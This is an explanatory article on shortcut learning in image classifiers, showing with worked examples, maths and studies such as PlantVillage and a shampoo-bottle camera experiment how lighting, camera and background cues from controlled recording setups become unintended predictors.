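# Shortcut learning from controlled recording conditions: masks, lighting and camera angle as unintended cues in vision models

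## What is a visual shortcut, and how does a controlled setup create one?

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. In computer vision, this feature often comes from the recording setup, such as the colour of the lamp, the make of the camera or the table under the object. The model scores well as long as the feature accompanies the right answer, and fails when it no longer does. Image collections from tightly controlled setups, such as a laboratory bench or a hospital scanner, are especially prone to this because one change in the setup affects hundreds of pictures at once.

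In an invented example, a laboratory wants a program that tells oak veneer from beech veneer. A technician photographs 500 pieces of oak under a yellowish lamp. The lamp then fails, and the technician photographs 500 pieces of beech under a bluish replacement. The team uses these pictures to train an image classifier, a program that takes in pixels and outputs one of the two labels. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the correct labels. The team hopes the classifier will use the grain of the wood, but "yellowish means oak" fits all 1,000 pictures just as well, and nothing in the procedure singles out the grain as the feature to use. When the team later photographs both woods under the bluish lamp, the classifier labels every piece beech.

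The grain is the *intended pattern*, the physical feature that the model is supposed to use. In other tasks it might be a lesion on a leaf or a fracture in a bone. The tint is a *recording cue*, any trace of how an image was made that a model could use to guess the label. "Yellowish means oak" is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when a recording cue changes. People decide which pattern is intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a network cannot infer this choice from training data that fit both the intended rule and the shortcut.

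### Why a random split does not expose the cue

Developers normally test a model on pictures it was not trained on. They usually get these through a *random split*, shuffling all the images and setting some aside, say a fifth. In the veneer case, the 200 test pictures would be roughly 100 yellowish ones of oak and 100 bluish ones of beech. The tint rule and the grain rule both get all 200 right, so the score cannot show which one the model uses.

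The cue need not be perfect for this to happen. Write $c$ for the recording cue and $y$ for the label. The best rule that looks only at the cue picks, for each value of $c$, the label that most often goes with it, and its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\max_y P(y \mid c).$$

A random split draws training and test images from the same pool, so $P(c)$ and $P(y \mid c)$ are the same in both sets, apart from sampling noise, and the rule keeps its accuracy. Suppose the yellowish lamp lit 90% of the oak and 10% of the beech, and the bluish lamp lit the rest. The tint rule then scores 90% in training and about 90% in the test. Its score changes only if the test set has a different link between lamp and wood. If the test set has equal numbers of both woods under each lamp, the score drops to 50%.

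Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut with a toy example, training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed. At least three cues separated the stars from the moons in the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Moving the shapes can reveal reliance on position, but revealing reliance on pixel count requires changing their size, because a test reveals reliance only on the cues it changes.

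Test images usually come from the same *sessions* as the training images. A session is a batch of images recorded together with one setup, usually on one day. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (Kang, 2026) measures how extensive this overlap can be. Some crop disease datasets attach greenhouse sensor readings to each photograph, and because many photographs share one set of readings, the readings can identify the session. In the split of one published study, 91.9% of the test images had a training image with identical readings. Kang then trained a classifier on the readings alone. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally, was 0.885 on a random split and 0.653 when Kang kept all images with the same readings on the same side of the split. This classifier used no pixels, but Kang notes that images also identify their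 session, because images from one session share the conditions under which the photographer took them.

Keeping groups together in this way is called a *grouped split*. The developer divides the data by session, subject, camera or site, so that no group appears in both the training and test sets. Many datasets lack the records this requires. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) describes a collection with many photographs of each item, in which a random split would put views of the same object into both sets. To prevent this, software grouped similar-looking consecutive photographs, then the team checked the groups on sheets of thumbnails and arrived at 172 objects. None of the public waste datasets in the paper's comparison releases records of which photographs show the same object.

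Even a grouped split can fail to reveal that a model relies on the lamp's tint. If the laboratory photographs oak under the yellowish lamp every Monday for a year, a model that identifies oak by the tint will still score well on held-out December sessions. A *shifted test*, whose images come from different recording conditions than the training images, exposes the shortcut, but developers often lack one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that validation and test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them scores well in both model selection and final evaluation.

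### Conditions that follow the label, vary freely or never change

Whether a controlled setup creates a shortcut depends on how each recording condition relates to the label. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a nearly clean experiment. The task was to tell apart shampoo bottles from two manufacturers by tiny differences in the printing of the batch code, which even trained experts have trouble seeing. Four people photographed the bottles with five phones in one room under controlled lighting, and each person took equal numbers of photos for each manufacturer and phone. By leaving out some combinations, the team made training sets with different links between phone and manufacturer. The test set was always the same and had no such link. The table gives the results for ResNet34, a standard image network.

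| Training set | Phones for manufacturer 1 | Phones for manufacturer 2 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | all five | all five | 97.4% |
| Partial | iPhone, Samsung | iPhone, Samsung | 95.7% |
| Disjoint | iPhone, Samsung | Huawei, Redmi | 50.5% |

In the disjoint set, the phone used to take each picture depends on the label, as the lamp does in the veneer case, and the network learned to classify pictures by phone. It assigned every iPhone and Samsung test picture to manufacturer 1 and nearly every Huawei and Redmi test picture to manufacturer 2. On pictures from the Vivo phone, which was absent from the training data, it was right 54% of the time.

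In the partial set the phone also varies, but independently of the label, so knowing that a picture came from an iPhone does not make any manufacturer more likely. This kind of variation is harmless noise. The network did about as well on the three unseen phones as on the two familiar ones, which is better than one might expect from two cameras, though differences between phones may be milder than those between, say, hospital scanners. For data collection, the checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends making sure that possible confounders, the conditions that could stand in for the label, vary across cases in every class.

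The room and its lighting never changed. A constant condition cannot predict the label, because every picture of either class has it, so the classifier could not have used the lamp as a shortcut. But the 97.4% also comes from that one room, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work under different lighting, such as the strip lights of a shop. This is one reason why the choice between fixing and varying conditions is not simple.

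In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) tested how image classifiers perform outside the familiar range of exposure. They read the camera metadata of 13 common vision datasets and found that 50 to 80% of the images came from cameras on automatic settings, and they infer from this that most are well exposed. They then photographed everyday objects under controlled light with many combinations of camera settings. All 23 classifiers did worse on the under- and overexposed pictures. Unfamiliarity is probably not the only reason, since a nearly black photograph also holds less information.

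### Available cues and used cues

That a cue is in the data is one fact, and that a particular model relies on it is another. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, draws the line in a way that carries over to images. An attribute $a$ is tied to a label $y$ in the training data if

$$P(y \mid a) \neq P(y),$$

that is, if knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. The lamp passes this test in the veneer case. The phone fails it in the partial set, and so does the constant room light, for the trivial reason that $a$ has only one value. A recording cue that passes is an *available cue*: some model could predict the label from it. A given trained model may rely on only some of the available cues, and those are its *used cues*.

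Showing that a cue is available takes different evidence from showing that a model uses it. To show that a cue is available, researchers can train any model on the cue alone and see whether it beats guessing, as they have done with scraps of background from PlantVillage, a popular collection of leaf photographs. To show that a particular trained model uses the cue, they need to test that model while changing the cue and keeping the object the same. Jackson and colleagues have both kinds of evidence. A network they trained to name the phone was right on 99.9% of test pictures, so the pixels clearly contain a trace of the phone. In the disjoint set, that trace also identifies the manufacturer, so it is available as a cue. The manufacturer classifier's score of 50.5% on the balanced test shows that it used this cue.

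### Capture bias and background bias

*Capture bias* means differences in device, lighting or operator habit that vary with the label and affect the whole image, including the object. *Background bias* means that certain objects tend to appear in certain scenes. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach, and that may report grazing sheep in a green, hilly landscape with no animals. Isolating the cow from its background removes the grass, but isolating the veneer does not remove the yellow, because the lamp also lit the wood.

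The two shortcuts also differ in how long they keep working. Most future photographs of cows will also show grass, so a rule based on grass will keep working much of the time. Oak is linked to a yellowish lamp only by one week's schedule, so a rule based on the lamp may fail when the schedule changes.

The term capture bias goes back to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. On cropped cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the datasets could still be told apart without the surrounding scene. This result doesn't measure capture bias alone, because the cars themselves differed, with many racing cars in one dataset and many side views in another. *A Deeper Look at Dataset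 Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) later described capture bias as the effect of the device and of the collector's preferences in viewpoint and lighting. Neither paper requires these differences to correlate with the label, but they can give a classifier a shortcut only if they do.

### From Clever Hans to shortcut learning

The best-documented early case of a visual shortcut is a horse named Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in the first years of the twentieth century. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under varied conditions, which he describes in detail in *Clever Hans*. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did.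 With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of tests when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was out of view. The cue was a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number.

When Hans wore smaller blinders, it was unclear in about a third of the tests whether he could see the questioner, and 72% of his answers in those tests were correct. Pfungst remarks that anyone who counted these as tests without sight would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signs. Someone who tries to block a cue in an image could make the same mistake if they don't check that the cue is fully hidden.

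Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to rely on fine differences in the colour of the walls, despite having poor colour vision, until the experimenters controlled for odour and the ability disappeared. The evidence for the story is thin, because the article's only source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, which the informant confirmed by email in 2019.

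The story that people in machine learning repeat most often has even weaker evidence behind it. An army trains a neural network to find tanks among trees. The network classifies even the held-back photographs correctly but fails on new ones, because all the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and all the others on a cloudy one. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions, found no primary source for any of them, and concluded that the incident probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on cloud, shadow or the development of the film. The story probably began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in the 1960s that the speaker's network had merely separated bright pictures from dim ones. Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who ran a real tank-recognition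 project in those years, reported no such failure, and that line of work used a kind of preprocessing that removes overall brightness.

Gwern also doubts that the underlying problem is common or serious today, partly because developers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. That may well hold for plain brightness, but ImageNet training did not prevent the problem in the shampoo classifiers. Jackson and colleagues started all five of their networks from it, and with separate phones for the two manufacturers, every network scored between 50% and 58%.

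Gwern's essay also reproduces a first-hand account that illustrates the problem better than the tank story. The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. The vials were in boxes sorted by class, so the students worked through one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a map of the influential pixels showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich advised always randomising the order of work, even without knowing what one is controlling for.

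Geirhos and colleagues gave such cases their current common name, shortcut learning, in a 2020 article. They discussed the horse and the rats alongside failures in vision, language and game-playing systems, and defined shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but do not transfer to harder conditions. They attributed shortcuts to both the opportunities a dataset offers and how a learner combines features into a rule. Delzer and Bender still find separate research communities studying the same problem under other names, such as "Clever Hans", "simplicity bias" or "distributionally robust optimization", and mostly citing work from their own community.

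## Why does training favour the recording cue when the real pattern is also in the image?

In the veneer photographs, the tint of the lamp and the grain of the wood both predict the label perfectly, so a classifier could use either or both. How much a network relies on a feature depends largely on its *predictivity*, which is how well it predicts the label, and its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the pixels. The tint and the grain are equally predictive, but the tint is far more available. The lamp shifts the colour of every pixel in the same direction, so an average over the image is enough to detect the tint, whereas the grain is a set of faint lines that differ from one piece of wood to the next.

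### How availability can outweigh predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two properties separately in artificial data. Each example had a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature. The predictivity of a feature $z$ was

$$\rho = P(y = \mathrm{sign}(z)),$$

the share of examples in which its sign matches the label. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut had the same or less. The team then multiplied each feature by a scale factor, spread it over 100 input values and added the two results together. A larger scale factor makes a feature bigger in the input without making it any more informative, so it changes availability alone.

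The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would have relied somewhat on the shortcut. The team therefore measured how much a trained network relied on the shortcut and subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance. They call the difference the shortcut bias, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the ideal classifier does.

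When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the larger one. They relied on a much larger shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias toward larger features grew with the number of layers in the network. Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Networks without one had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce it.

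Hermann and colleagues also derived the bias mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. With ReLU, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the scale factor and $\mu$ is a number that rises with predictivity, so a larger scale can make up for low predictivity. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so it predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

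In a test on images, the team drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet18, a smaller relative of the network in the shampoo experiment, relied more on the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle even if it was less predictive. A lamp's tint covers the whole picture, so by this measure it is about as available as a cue can be. The team also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Networks relied less on the background when the birds were larger, or when the team removed patches of background or turned it grey. These changes also affected networks already trained on ImageNet, though the earlier training helped.

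Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied the measures of predictivity and availability to existing image datasets. They define the availability of a labelling by how closely it aligns with the directions in which the network's outputs change fastest during training. On Waterbirds and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, the shortcut labels were less predictive than the true labels but more available. The researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so this is an explanation after the fact. In a cleaner test, they varied the size of a corner patch on images of digits from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels and found that larger patches were more available.

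### A classifier with two features

A small calculation shows how the size of a feature affects training. Let the label be +1 for oak and −1 for beech, and reduce each photograph to two numbers. The lamp feature $x_1$ is +3 under the yellowish lamp and −3 under the bluish one. The grain feature $x_2$ is +0.3 for oak and −0.3 for beech. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes a score

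$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and answers "oak" if the score is positive. The *margin* of an image is $ys$, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Training starts with both weights at zero and lowers the average of $\log(1+e^{-ys})$ by gradient descent, a series of small steps in the direction that reduces this loss fastest.

If lamp and grain always agree with the label, many pairs of weights classify every image correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that whenever a straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights keep growing under gradient descent, but their ratio approaches that of the *maximum-margin* solution. This solution is the pair of weights with the smallest $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ that gives every image a margin of at least 1.

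In the veneer case, every image imposes the same condition, $3w_1 + 0.3w_2 \geq 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy it are

$$w_1 = \frac{3}{3^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.330, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.3}{3^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.033.$$

The lamp contributes $3 \times 0.330 = 0.99$ of the margin and the grain contributes 0.01. A feature ten times as large gets ten times the weight, so it contributes a hundred times as much.

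If the laboratory swaps the lamps, the margin becomes $-0.99 + 0.01 = -0.98$ and the classifier gets every image wrong. If a neutral light holds the lamp feature at zero, the classifier still gets every image right using the grain, but the margin is only 0.01. A drift of 0.03 in the lamp feature, a hundredth of its usual size, is enough to cancel that margin.

This result is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models, which include logistic regression, have little shortcut bias. They used overlapping classes and a squared-error loss, so one set of weights fits best, and a model can offset a feature's smaller scale with a larger weight. In the veneer case, countless pairs of weights fit perfectly, and the scale of the features determines which pair training approaches.

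### When the lamp sometimes disagrees

Suppose the technician mixed up the lamps for 5% of the pieces in each class. At the first step, the weights move in proportion to the average of $yx$, which is $0.95 \times 3 - 0.05 \times 3 = 2.7$ for the lamp and 0.3 for the grain. Multiplying by the feature sizes gives contributions of 8.1 and 0.09, so the lamp's contribution after the first step is still 90 times the grain's.

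*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a general condition for this early preference in a linear model. If the shortcut has strength $\beta_s$ and agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of the images, and the core feature has strength $\beta_c$, the condition is

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

With strengths of 3 and 0.3, it holds whenever the lamp matches more than 55% of the labels.

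The maximum-margin solution, however, is now completely different. The weights must satisfy both

$$3w_1 + 0.3w_2 \geq 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -3w_1 + 0.3w_2 \geq 1,$$

and the smallest ones that do are $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 \approx 3.33$. The lamp gets no weight at all. The share of mixed-up images doesn't matter here, and even one would give the same result.

But gradient descent takes a long time to get there. The table tracks the two contributions to the score with a learning rate (step size) of 0.1.

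| Step | Lamp's contribution | Grain's contribution | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 95% |
| about 2,700 | 1.8 | 1.8 | rises to 100% |
| about 630 million | 1.5 | 14.7 | 100% |

Accuracy reaches 95% at the first step and stays there for some 2,700 steps. Developers often stop training when the score on held-out images no longer improves, and with a random split that score would also stay flat at 95%. If they stop then, the classifier has learned to classify by the lamp, and it will get every image wrong once the lamps are swapped. Even after the classifier relies mainly on the grain, the lamp's contribution settles near 1.5. It becomes unimportant only because the grain's contribution keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

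Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied almost the same four-point problem. They proved that the shortcut's contribution, relative to the intended feature's, shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, and that it shrinks more slowly when the shortcut agrees with the label more often. The model learns the correlation in the early steps, while the loss is still high on all images. By the time the images where the shortcut disagrees with the label dominate the gradient, the gradient has become very small.

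To test for this effect in neural networks, researchers built a dataset in which an added feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies add no information and leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Yet networks trained with the copies relied more on the added feature than networks trained without them, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs. So a few conflicting images can change what a classifier would eventually learn, but ordinary training may stop before they have much effect.

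### Memorising the exceptions

The example favours the grain in one respect, because the same small weight on the grain works for every piece of wood. In real photographs, some objects are harder to tell apart than others. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate two classes by the intended features grow with the number of images, so a small group of conflicting images needs much smaller weights than the full set. The solution with the smallest weights overall therefore uses the shortcut for most images and the intended features just enough to correct the exceptions. In this case, even endless training leaves some weight on the shortcut.

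A classifier may also fit the training examples that contradict the shortcut without learning the intended pattern. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues gave a linear model a feature of size 1 that always matched the label, a shortcut of size 10 that matched 90% of the labels, and 298 inputs of noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but scored below 40% on new data in which the shortcut matched only 10% of the labels. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the roughly 100 that contradicted it.

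Photographs have thousands of pixels in which a network can find such accidental details, so it may not learn much from a handful of conflicting images. More conflicting images should help. The proof in Puli and colleagues requires the number of inputs to exceed a multiple of the number of conflicting examples, so it no longer applies once there are enough of them.

Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for shortcuts to training's tendency to maximise the margin, and propose losses that push all images towards equal margins. Lim and colleagues reply that this can't be the only cause, showing that a linear network can still favour the shortcut under a strong penalty on large margins. The two results are compatible because they assume different data. Puli and colleagues assume that the perfect feature has exactly the same size in every example, whereas Lim and colleagues assume that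 images vary within each group, as real ones do.

### Networks that build their own features

The veneer classifier receives the lamp and the grain as ready-made numbers. A neural network has to construct such features from pixels while it learns to use them, and the theory for that is much less complete. The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that maximum-margin results extend to some neural networks, but these results describe where training ends up after unlimited time, and convergence can be extremely slow.

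LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a case where the network must build the intended feature from two inputs. The label depends on whether these inputs are equal, so neither predicts it alone. A third input matches the label most of the time. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and that this suppresses learning of the intended rule. Accuracy on examples where the third input conflicts with the label tends to zero, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

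The full proof covers only the case in which the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network does eventually learn the rule but keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

Availability also depends on the network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used artificial features, each defined by whether a hidden subset of bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make a feature more complex and so less available, while random label errors make it noisier and so less predictive. Transformers coped better with noisy features but had trouble with complex ones, even when these were highly predictive. Plain fully connected networks showed the opposite tendency. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not explain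 the whole difference.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how much a network relies on the cue. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes networks trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a red or green patch in the corner that revealed the correct label. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of images, relied on the patch more than one trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

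In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that strengthens many features at the same rate. They marked each training digit with a single pixel whose position indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, the SGD network relied mainly on the digit and did better than the Muon network on unmarked digits. The Muon network did better when the pixel was brighter. SGD concentrated on whichever feature was stronger, so recording cues are a problem for it mostly because they are often strong.

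### A noisy pattern and more data

So far the intended pattern has predicted the label perfectly. When it doesn't, even an ideal learner can benefit from using the recording cue. Suppose that worn surfaces make the grain misleading for 20% of the pieces, while the lamp is misleading for 5%, independently of the grain. Then only the lamp indicates the correct label in $0.95 \times 0.20 = 19\%$ of the images, and only the grain does in $0.05 \times 0.80 = 4\%$. The most accurate rule for these data therefore follows the lamp whenever the two disagree. A learner with no preference for simple features would learn the same rule and fail just as badly once the lamps changed.

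Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe how the amount of data affects the choice. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule $p$ and $N$ images, the cost to minimise is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors and uncertainty cost. A simple rule wins when there are few images. A more complex rule wins once its better predictions have paid for its longer description.

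If the lamp matches 95% of the labels and the grain matches all of them, the lamp rule needs about 0.29 extra bits per image to encode the labels. If the grain rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice at roughly 3,500 images. If the lamp matches every label, the lamp rule needs no extra bits, and the grain rule never becomes the better choice, no matter how many photographs the laboratory adds.

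More data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a small watermark taken from a set of patterns specific to each recording environment. The watermarks predicted the label well, but a network had to memorise many of them to benefit. The theory predicts that as the data grow, a network will switch from the colour to the digit's shape, and later to the watermarks if they predict the label better than the shape does. The trained networks switched in this order. A very large collection from one laboratory could therefore lead a network to rely less on the obvious tint of the lamp and more on subtler traces of the individual session, if those still help to predict the label.

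## How much can a model learn from the recording setup alone?

The most direct measurements come from PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,305 photographs of single leaves on plain paper. Each of its 38 classes is either a healthy crop or a crop with a particular disease, such as "healthy blueberry" or "tomato with late blight". Networks trained on it usually classify more than 98% of held-out pictures correctly. A much simpler program, given only eight pixels from the edge of each picture, classifies 49% correctly.

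### Leaves on grey or black paper

*An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015) describes how the collection was built. Two technicians took most of the pictures at agricultural research stations in the United States. They went to field trials in which the crop had one disease, picked leaves, laid each on grey or black paper and photographed it outdoors with a compact camera in automatic mode. They usually took four to seven pictures of each leaf, turning it between shots. The team then cropped away much of the paper and rotated the pictures so that every leaf pointed upwards.

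The technicians took pictures in both sun and cloud because farmers would do the same with their phones. But this variety prevents a shortcut only if it is independent of the disease, as the choice of phone was in the partial shampoo set. Pictures from one visit to a single-disease trial share a label, a place and probably the weather and the sheet of paper. The whole collection can therefore include every kind of light even if most pictures of a given disease come from one or two afternoons.

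A plain paper background seemed safe because it doesn't suggest a disease the way grass suggests a cow. To check whether networks relied on the recording setup, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained them on three versions of a collection of leaf photographs. Their best network reached a mean F1 score of 0.9934 on the colour pictures, 0.9925 on leaves cut out from the paper and 0.9800 on greyscale pictures.

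A network can do almost as well without the paper behind the leaves, but one trained on whole pictures may still use it. The team corrected very strong colour casts in some parts of the collection while cutting out the leaves, but other recording cues, such as sharpness or the direction of the light, may have remained.

### Eight pixels from the border

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, did the opposite, discarding the leaf and keeping only eight background pixels from each 256 × 256 picture: the four corners and the middle of each side. Using the software's default settings, Noyan trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote on the answer) on a random 80% of the pictures and kept the other 20% for testing.

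The forest classified 49.0% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 38 classes. The largest class, orange leaves with citrus greening, makes up 10.1% of the collection, so always predicting that class would also do far worse than the forest.

As a control, Noyan ran the same procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got 11.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The procedure therefore doesn't produce high scores by itself. But MNIST is an easy control because its digits sit in the centre of a uniform background. Photographs taken under randomised conditions would have been a more informative control.

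The background paper has no natural connection with any disease, so Noyan concluded that the information must come from capture bias. Noyan added that the 49.0% accuracy understates this bias, because the random forest was untuned and used less than 0.1% of the background.

But the random split probably inflates the score. If a leaf has four pictures and one is in the test set, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set, taken moments earlier on the same paper in the same light. The forest could often succeed by matching these pictures. For 41,112 of the images, Mohanty and colleagues knew which pictures showed the same leaf, and they kept pictures of the same leaf on the same side of the split. Noyan used a plain random split for comparability with other work on PlantVillage. The 49.0% is therefore relevant to published scores from such splits,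 but the border would probably be less predictive for a picture of a new leaf.

Some of the eight pixels may also show leaf instead of paper. According to Hughes and Salathé, corn and squash leaves were too large for one frame, so the technicians photographed them in sections. These two crops make up about 10.5% of the pictures. Even if the forest classified all of them correctly, it must have been right on about 43% of the rest, so these two crops cannot explain the result.

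It is less clear how much the eight pixels reveal about disease. Each class combines a crop with a health status, and five crops, including orange and soybean, have only one class each. These crops make up 26% of the pictures, and for them anything that identifies the crop or its research station also gives the full label. The overall score therefore doesn't show how well the forest could tell early blight from late blight on tomatoes, for example.

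### Blur before and after removing the background

Noyan also tested whether removing the background removes the bias. For every picture, Noyan measured the blur of the whole image, the leaf alone and the background alone, and trained a separate random forest on each number. The forests scored 11.7%, 10.0% and 10.8%. Blur predicted the class about equally well with and without the background, so removing the background did not remove this cue.

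The scores are well above the 2.6% for guessing, but close to the 10.1% for always naming the largest class. Given a useless input, though, a default random forest would usually guess roughly in proportion to the class sizes rather than always name the largest class, and would score about 4.7%. The blur values therefore probably carry some information.

Some of that information may not come from the recording. Measures of sharpness generally respond to edges, and a leaf with spots or a toothed margin has more edges than a smooth one. Cutting out the leaf can also add a sharp outline to both parts of the picture. The blur test is therefore much weaker evidence than the eight-pixel test. The better reason to expect capture bias in a cut-out leaf is that the same light fell on the leaf and the paper.

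### The dispute over the fall from 99% to 31%

In 2016, Mohanty and colleagues also tested their networks on two small sets of pictures from the web, mostly from sources such as agricultural advisory services. Accuracy fell from about 99% to 31.40% on the first set, of 121 pictures, and 31.69% on the second, of 119. These figures are for the best network on each set, so a network chosen in advance might have done worse. The best network on the first set was trained on cut-out leaves, so removing the paper background from the training pictures did not prevent the fall.

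The team, which included both founders of PlantVillage, wrote that more, and more variable, data "alone will be sufficient" to raise the accuracy substantially. They had varied the amount of training data but did not report whether more varied training pictures improved the results on web pictures.

Noyan replied that such a large fall may be due to bias in the dataset, in which case collecting more data would not help, and also predicted that models trained on PlantVillage would do significantly worse even on new pictures taken under similar conditions. Someone could test this prediction, and help settle the dispute, by photographing new leaves on the same kind of paper with the same camera on other days. If accuracy stayed near 99%, traces of the original sessions could not explain much of the fall on web pictures.

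The two positions are closer than they seem, because Noyan accepts that new pictures can reduce the bias if the collectors are very careful. Pictures of every disease in every kind of light would weaken the link between session and label, but more visits to single-disease trials would preserve it.

Adding field pictures can create a new cue. Noyan gives the example of an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, on which Konstantinos Ferentinos reported an accuracy of 99.53% in 2018. Eighteen classes had only field pictures, 28 had only laboratory pictures and 12 had both. A model that can tell the two kinds of picture apart can therefore rule out the 28 laboratory-only classes for any field picture, and the 18 field-only classes for any laboratory picture.

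By itself, this cue helps little on average. It leaves 30 or 40 candidate classes, so guessing among them would succeed only about 3% of the time, and it cannot explain an accuracy of 99.53%. But it can fully separate any class with only field pictures from any class with only laboratory pictures. If a crop's healthy leaves were photographed in the laboratory and its diseased ones in the field, a model could tell them apart without using any information from the leaf.

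### Does a trained network use the background?

The eight-pixel test shows that the background contains a cue, but not that networks trained on whole pictures use it. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they do.

In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four common networks on whole pictures from a 15-class version of PlantVillage. They then tested these networks on 20 × 20 pixel patches from the four corners and the centre. Average accuracy was 87.5% on whole pictures and 12.9% on patches, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Patch accuracy ranged from 9.1 to 19.1% across networks and positions.

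That small advantage may come from unequal class sizes. On DeepWeeds, a collection of weed photographs, patches scored 51.7% against 11.1% for guessing, but nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the team balanced the classes. The team did not run this check for PlantVillage. In a widely used 15-class selection from PlantVillage, the largest class holds 15.5% of the pictures, so always naming that class would beat the average patch score.

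The low scores don't prove that the networks ignored the background either. The software enlarged each patch about elevenfold to fit the network's input, and the result looks nothing like a training picture, so a network might use the colour of the paper around a leaf and still fail on a blurry square of paper.

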